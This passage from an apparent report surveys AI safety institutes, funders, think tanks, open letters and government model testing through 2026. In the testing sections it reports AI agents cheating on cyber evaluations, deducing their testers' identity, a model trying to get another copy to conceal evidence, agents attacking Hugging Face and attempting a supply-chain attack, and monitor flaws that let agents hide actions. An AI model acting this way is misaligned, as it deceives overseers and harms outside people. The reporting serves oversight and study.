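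Former staff told Ough that they believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work, but nobody has produced a document that proves it. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and also studied large questions about the future, outlived FHI, which is evidence against a general hostility to such research. It was more conventional, and other academics could recognise its work more easily. The governance team that left the university in 2021 also survived. FHI's senior staff had discussed leaving too, but they valued the Oxford name, which helped make an odd subject respectable. Staying meant that the faculty controlled whether FHI could hire.

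### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to create a research field by paying outside researchers to work in it. FLI began in 2014, and volunteers still ran it when it held a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Afterwards, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for research to keep AI beneficial, and FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it.

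Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the competition, which nearly 300 teams and individuals entered. AI experts reviewed short proposals, the stronger applicants advanced to a second round, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. Musk's terms allowed FLI to pay out only $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to fund shorter projects. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000.

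The panel chose 37 projects. Several studied how machines could learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Others covered AI that explains its decisions, human control of autonomous weapons, and the economic effects of AI. The grants also funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre. To spread the money further, organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this drove away some strong applicants from leading institutions and left too little work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that later produced today's frontier models.

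FHI researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. The field was small, and many of the people who judged this research already knew one another. A former director of MIRI worked for Open Philanthropy's partner organisation GiveWell, and MIRI's director at the time shared a house with two of its analysts. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals, of which ten advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed the staff ties itself, and they do not show that the panel chose badly.

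About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) who would probably have done similar work anyway. Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

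About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money, and six of those appeared to have gone fairly well. The foundation judged its own marginal effect on drawing researchers into AI safety "probably relatively small", because FLI would have run the competition without it. It had also become more worried that researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant, then carry on as before.

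This review is unusually candid for a funder, and it considers what would have happened otherwise. But FLI staff read it before publication, and it covers only the first half of the three-year programme. It measures activity among academics and does not address whether any developer trained or released a model differently because of the 37 projects.

### CSER, CHAI and LawZero

By Sandberg's account, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as its founding director; the *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2013. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported CSER, has joked that its main contribution was to give a respectable answer when someone asks who says that existential risks are real.

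The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The center studies machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it. Russell had already won one of FLI's 2015 grants for work on that problem.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Because LawZero plans to build a working system, it may one day have to ask, as OpenAI did, whether a nonprofit can keep up with companies without becoming like them.

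### Did the institutes help to start the race?

Critics say these institutes sped up the development they were trying to make safe, by convincing ambitious people that powerful AI was near and introducing them to investors. Some people in AI safety share this worry. Respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* named support for the leading AGI companies, and the race that resulted, among the movement's mistakes.

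MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has links to DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel had been funding MIRI since a fundraiser that began in 2005. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel through MIRI's annual conference and secured his backing for the company. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments and inspired another of DeepMind's founders.

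Tallinn, who was also a MIRI donor, approached Hassabis in early 2011 after hearing him speak at a conference. They may have met at FHI's first conference on AI, where Hassabis spoke that January. Tallinn wanted AI companies to know the arguments about safety, and he later invested in DeepMind.

OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind's success and its purchase by Google, and they had also read the institutes' work. Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, paid for FLI's grants in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. Ough reports that Sam Altman called the book "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Both men must have known of the book's warning about superintelligence before they started a company that would try to build it.

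Defenders reply that the institutes supplied introductions and some early money, but not the technology. DeepMind already existed when Tallinn approached Hassabis. The advances of the 2010s came from machine learning, and Sandberg notes that they surprised even insiders. A company that could pay $600 million for DeepMind could have bought or built another laboratory, and fear of Google's dominance was a reason to start a competitor even for people who had not read Bostrom. This is a good argument against the claim that the institutes caused the race, but a weaker one against the claim that they brought it forward by a year or two, which would matter if safety research needed the time.

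No one can observe how the 2010s would have gone without MIRI or FHI, so the size of their effect, good or bad, remains a guess. The case for crediting FHI with Leike's later work rests on a personal connection followed by an outcome, as does the critics' case about DeepMind.

Defenders also reply that someone was going to build these companies, and it was better for the founders to have heard the arguments about safety. That is true only if founders who have heard them behave differently once they are competing. OpenAI's founders had heard them, and the company still resumed testing within days of the server crash that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

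## Think tanks, industry bodies and open letters

Lawmakers can impose terms on AI developers, whereas research institutes can only try to persuade them. But few lawmakers have time to work out what a paper on alignment means for a bill, so think tanks do this for them. Think tanks write analysis and proposals for policymakers, while a research institute can count a discovery as a success even if no policymaker knows about it yet.

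A lobby group also brings proposals to legislators, but its client has chosen the conclusion before the analysis begins. A trade association does the same for a whole industry, and its member companies fund it and agree its positions. The differences are hard to see from outside because all these bodies publish reports and brief the same officials. One practical test is whether a body could publish a finding its funders hate and still exist a year later.

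### From GovAI to the Anthropic Institute

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021, resembles a research institute in that it publishes academic papers, but many of them end in a proposal. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggest that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. As evidence of support, they cite a survey led by Schuett in which 93% of experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

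RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are think tanks whose researchers have testified to Congress about AI. RAND also studies many other subjects. The AI Now Institute, a think tank in New York, concentrates on the harm that AI systems already do and on the power of the companies that sell them.

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are membership bodies founded by companies. Most of the Partnership's members are now nonprofits and civic groups. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum calls itself an industry non-profit for the safe development of frontier AI, and it runs a fund for independent safety research. It is still the closest thing in this field to a trade association, because its only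 members are the companies it might criticise.

Developers have also founded their own policy institutes. Anthropic opened the Anthropic Institute in March 2026, led by co-founder Jack Clark and staffed by about 30 people from three of the company's existing research teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Its subjects include jobs, misuse and control over self-improving systems. In its announcement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026), Anthropic justified the institute by its access to "information available only to builders of frontier AI systems" and promised candid reports.

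That is an advantage no university has. According to Techzine's *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks*, Anthropic also keeps its policy department separate, under a different head. But like any company laboratory, the institute can publish unwelcome findings only if its parent company will tolerate them.

### How proposals reach policy

Think tanks and industry bodies draft text for legislators, lend them staff, rate companies and bring rivals together. Their effect on laws and company policies is harder to document.

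In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a detailed draft plan for licensing developers of advanced AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, quotes an email in which he said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not final.

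By that autumn, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a legislative framework that included licences. The timing is consistent with influence, but Politico does not show that any of the senators' text came from Alstott's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to adopt licensing. The evidence of influence is therefore weak, and Congress did not enact the framework.

Nonprofits can lend staff to Congress and federal agencies because a 1970 American law lets them pay the salaries of people who work there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses this law to place fellows who know about technology. One fellow joined the Senate Commerce Committee and later took a permanent job there, after working largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. The act has several provisions on AI research, but Congress passed it in the summer of 2022, probably before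 the fellow arrived, and nobody has linked a particular clause to the fellow's work.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a supportive assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Horizon evidently supplies the government with staff, but this doesn't show that it changes what the government does.

Ratings put pressure on companies without legislation. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic came top of a think tank's twice-yearly safety ranking in July 2026, while the industry as a whole failed to deal with "existential" threats. A ranking like this could change policy if a big customer or a law attached consequences to the grade. Otherwise its influence is very hard to trace, because a company that improves its practices has little reason to say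 a bad grade prompted the change.

The effect of bringing rival companies together is easier to trace, because they can adopt a proposal themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share safety information. This links the Forum directly to company policy, but Felstead notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. Outsiders cannot check what the companies have told one another under the agreement. The Forum's members also score higher than other companies for keeping their voluntary commitments, though they may have been more careful before they joined.

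Competition law limits what rivals can agree to. If several developers together delayed their models until they had finished safety tests, a regulator might treat the delay as an illegal restriction of output. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies even from beneficial cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Some companies still cooperate without an intermediary. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

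### The 2023 dispute over congressional fellows

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the foundation's money. The foundation had effectively created Horizon, the group that runs the fellowship, in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

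The fellowships were a small part of the foundation's spending on policy. The foundation had given CSET a founding grant of $55 million and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk, received $5.2 million in 2022.

Critics complained that this money drew attention to distant catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, added that licensing would entrench the leading companies, since only a few could comply. Critics also objected to conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of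 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had also once been on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and does not direct them to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy said its OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put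 any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

Fortune (2023) described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence", which goes too far. Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, along with the OpenAI job. The public could not easily see Horizon's funding, and the former congressman David Skaggs asked for it to be fully disclosed. Whether any fellow changed a bill remains unknown. Senate offices said that their members made their own decisions, but this is weak evidence because they would have said so in any case.

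### Company money and the capture argument

Since 2023 the developers themselves have become very large potential funders. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, an organisation that has since disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports. Much of this is for health research, but the foundation also funds work on AI's effects on jobs and on making society resilient to AI.

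Anthropic committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects. In October 2026 it announced a fund that would receive 5% of its shares, if stockholders approved, and might make large donations to nonprofits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. At the $1.3 trillion valuation of Anthropic's public offering in November, the 5% would be worth about $65 billion. Every policy group that studies AI now has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

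A body is captured when it comes to serve the company it should scrutinise. This can happen without anyone ordering it, because groups that hope for a grant may avoid awkward questions, and those that keep asking them may run out of money. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, claimed that numerous safety groups privately agreed with it but were afraid of losing relationships or future funding. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. He did not name the groups, so nobody else can check the claim, and more than 1,000 people did sign the statement.

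The usual reply is that funding does not settle whether an analysis, such as a RAND estimate of the risk from AI-designed weapons, is right, and that critics of the industry have donors too. Funding ties are also a poor guide to what people will argue. Anthropic was expected to gain from licensing, but its co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most and leave start-ups alone, though several experts disputed this.

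This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that readers can check the analysis. Horizon's co-founder says its fellowships exist because government offices lack technical staff, and those offices are poorly placed to spot a subtle error in a think tank's report. The reply also doesn't cover analyses that nobody wrote. In a forum discussion of the Politico article, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, one commenter passed on an activist's complaint that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause, for fear of losing influence with AI companies. Raji feared that philanthropic money would produce too much regulation of the wrong kind, while the activist thought it produced too little pressure, and both could be right about what the money fails to fund.

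Some grants contain partial safeguards. When OpenAI gave $2 million in November 2026 for research on AI and children, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Such terms make it harder to suppress a result, although OpenAI still chose the subject.

### Election spending in 2026

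Companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules instead of state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and $100 million of its funding had ties to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Two former members of Congress founded Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter regulation. Its political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate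 ads* (2025).

Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. CNBC counted about $78.5 million from both sides combined in federal filings up to 20 October, 74% of it in primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The groups' own totals are later and may include spending that CNBC did not count. Some donors on both sides remain anonymous.

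The largest contest was a Democratic primary for Congress in which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%.

Win rates are also a poor measure of influence. At least 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state regulations that its donors oppose. Its money may have more influence in Congress, where blocking a law takes less support than passing one.

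After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the spending that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its purpose was for companies and their critics to meet regularly, agree on good practice and then follow it. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to the VentureBeat report *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). It has mainly published reports and guidelines, and in late 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents.

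Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) hoping to shape how companies behaved. At the time, it called ethical principles "only a first step" and said they needed to be accompanied by binding safeguards. It resigned on 13 October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an increasingly small role in PAI, and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically.

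Access Now and the Partnership on AI disagreed partly about aims. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership would never adopt that position. The Partnership worked by consensus, so it could publish only what its least willing member would accept, and some of its members were technology companies. An organisation with more modest demands might have been satisfied. In its 2020 annual report, the Partnership listed consensus-building among the year's successes.

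But Access Now's complaint that companies had not changed does not depend on anyone's view of facial recognition. Access Now had attended the discussions and had no obvious reason to invent the complaint. However, this was one organisation's judgment after a single year, and a company might have altered a product without telling it. The Frontier Model Forum has no civil society members, so it avoids disputes and protest resignations of this kind.

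### What open letters asked for and what followed

An open letter needs no staff or budget, and its signatories can reach the public without first persuading an official. Five letters on AI risk differ greatly in how much they would require of developers.

The letter that the Future of Life Institute released around its Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk's gift, which paid for most of the institute's 2015 grants, followed almost immediately, a more direct result than any other open letter has had. The letter did not call for anyone to give anything up, and many of the researchers who supported it stood to gain from new grants.

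In March 2023 the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed this letter as well. The letter, quoted in part by Longterm Wiki, argued that developers should build powerful systems only when confident that the "risks will be manageable". It gave a threshold and a duration, so anyone could see whether developers complied, and the leading developers did not pause.

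Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, which was easy to do because it did not require their companies to do anything. The statement made the subject respectable, and governments held their first AI Safety Summit that November, but they had many other reasons to meet in the year after ChatGPT's release.

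The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the most demanding, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The statement did not specify how to measure either condition, so it is unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. By November 2026, some members of Congress were calling for bans on self-improving AI, though a year of alarming news may also have influenced them.

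More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) records 1,324 signatures by early August.

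*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstates the letter in its headline. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for any company to slow down now. The wording was loose enough to attract people who disagreed about slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories did not want a pause. Others plainly did want to go slower, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

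Addressing the government also meant that the signatories' employers did not have to do anything immediately. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement. Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed but wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

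The phrase spread quickly. Amodei used it in the title of his September essay, and the same month the sponsors of three state AI laws used it in a letter urging developers to coordinate on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). In November a report commissioned by California's governor proposed that the state should be able to "cap" AI self-improvement, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the governor-elect promised to start work on its recommendations in January. The employees may deserve some credit, since they made it harder to dismiss the worry as an outsider's fantasy. But the state lawmakers pointed to the behaviour of AI models as a "warning shot", and they might have written much the same letter if no employee had signed anything. The employees had asked for an international effort, which California cannot organise alone.

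## Government testing institutes and outside evaluators

Government and private testing bodies get to examine AI models before the public does, which people who draft bills and sign open letters seldom can. Nearly all of these bodies work with the developer's permission. How much they can achieve depends on what they may see, what they may publish and whether they can stop a release.

A tester may discover that a new model will help with a cyberattack. If the tester saw only the finished product, they may not be able to tell what went wrong in training. If the contract forbids publication, customers and legislators hear only what the developer chooses to tell them. If the tester cannot stop the release, the discovery makes no difference unless the developer acts on it.

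| Body | What it may see | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Its own reports on named models | No |
| US institute (AISI, then CAISI, now CAISSI) | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Guidance, benchmarks and joint reports | No |
| METR | Whatever each agreement allows, sometimes including internal systems | Its own reports, sometimes with the developer's redactions | No |
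| Apollo Research | Whatever each agreement allows | Findings on named models, sometimes with the developer's redactions | No |

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the government's science and technology department and says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It started with much more money than its American counterpart. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, gives its funding as £100 million, compared with $10 million for the American institute in 2024–25.

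The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an executive order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

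METR studies what AI agents can do and whether they behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer does not share. The European Union's AI Office is mainly a regulator and has legal powers over developers.

### How a pre-deployment test works

A pre-deployment test examines a model before its developer releases it to users. The tester and the developer first negotiate which models the tester will get, for how long, and who will see the results first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the terms that OpenAI published in September 2026. They cover four areas to test and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers often accept such a delay because announcing an unfixed flaw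 helps attackers. The delay also lets a developer announce the fix together with the flaw.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints, which are saved versions of an unfinished model, as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the company Pattern Labs. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to fix what testers find. But later training can change the model, so the results may not hold for the version that people use.

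The testers then choose their tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work on its own, whether it would deceive people or undermine oversight, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems. The score depends partly on how much the testers do to draw out the model's abilities. The British institute found that agents could solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate a model.

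The testers also have to read what the model did before they can trust its score. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some agents also learn about their testers. In April the institute put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and took steps to hide who was running it. The agent still worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

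Finally, the testers report to the developer, who may dispute the findings, change a safeguard or release the model as it is. A summary often appears in the system card, the document published with a new model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. OpenAI released the model in the summer of 2026. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models, which is reassuring only if those models were safe.

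Even a perfect score can be hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour during internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that far fewer such faults in a future model might be grounds for more concern, because the model could have learned to hide them. It concluded that a traditional pre-deployment test cannot distinguish an honest model from one that is very good at deception, and that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

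### The British cyber tests

The British institute's most concrete public results are about hacking. It gives models separate exercises, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

Digital Today reports scores that the institute published on 30 April 2026. On the hardest separate exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one exercise that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

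In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, one of the institute's cyber ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, which suggested that the advance was not limited to one company. In May the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had quickened.

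The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company with sensitive commercial research. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved the range, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute wrote that the range "was solved the first time we used it." GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help.

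Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the AI Security Institute had switched off the safeguards that stop these models from assisting in attacks. The institute acknowledges that its earlier ranges also lacked defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. Solving a range therefore doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But the institute described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research that the institute had not seen before and may be capable of more than it observed.

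Two models have now solved the hardest test available, so it can no longer show which of them is better at hacking or how much better the next model will be. If a range takes five months to build and is obsolete on its first day, the institute will struggle to give ministers early warning.

### Findings that changed a safeguard

A test result is an output, and a report that ministers read may count as uptake. Showing that testing affected behaviour requires an example of a developer that changed something because of what the testers found.

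The clearest case is a review of the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for the review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get round security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using.

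METR and Redwood have not verified those fixes, so the evidence for them is OpenAI's own statement. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers were there, and it might have found some of the flaws later by itself. Still, OpenAI was relying on the flawed system when the researchers arrived, so it is reasonable to think that outsiders got at least some of the flaws fixed sooner.

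The timing probably helped, because the review began on the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it had a strong reason to look cooperative. Patching software is also much cheaper than delaying a model, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would postpone a release on an evaluator's advice.

METR published a similar exercise on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and the British institute's researchers have tested the monitors of several frontier companies. These reviews address a danger that a test just before release can miss, because the developer may already have used the model internally for weeks.

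Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. During a routine cyber evaluation at the British institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). On 1 October it described changes to its own security and listed the work that remained.

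### The access dispute of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official explained the request by saying that the companies are American and that Washington applies the same policy to every new frontier model. The official added that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

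A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said publicly that it was still working closely with Washington and both companies. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety.

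Anthropic had already declined to provide Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the American policy did not keep every new model from the British, at least after the US government had finished with it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

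The institute kept some of its access. It published another study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, and its December results covered GPT-6.2 Astra with the usual safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so OpenAI was presumably still cooperating. The December announcement does not specify whether the institute tested the model before release or whether American officials tested it first. By late October the institute had published a study of Mythos 5 but none of Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether Washington ever withdrew the request.

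Whether an institute can do its job if it needs developers' consent depends on what the job is. The British institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, and it can often do that by testing a model a few weeks late. It could also wait for the public release and test the model as a customer. Some developers also have their own reasons to cooperate, and told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen the British institute because it did the best work.

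Relying on developers' consent is a poor way to ensure that dangerous models are checked before anyone can use them. The institute lost its access in September through no fault of its own, because a foreign government asked two companies to make it wait and British law gave it no way to insist. Waiting for the public release would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic restricted the model to selected American organisations. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider dangerous, which are the ones a safety institute most needs to see.

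A legal right of access would have strengthened the institute's position, but it might not have been enough. A British law could compel a company that wants to sell in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. The American government has stronger means of control. According to Business Standard, it blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

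### American guidance and the international network

The United States also relies largely on developers' consent for its own testing. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a framework to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by early August and was still discussing the next steps. Developers may decline to take part. A company that wants government contracts or fears new restrictions may feel less free to refuse, but this pressure depends on the White House's attitude at the time.

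CAISSI has also helped the company Scale AI develop DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, and that the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

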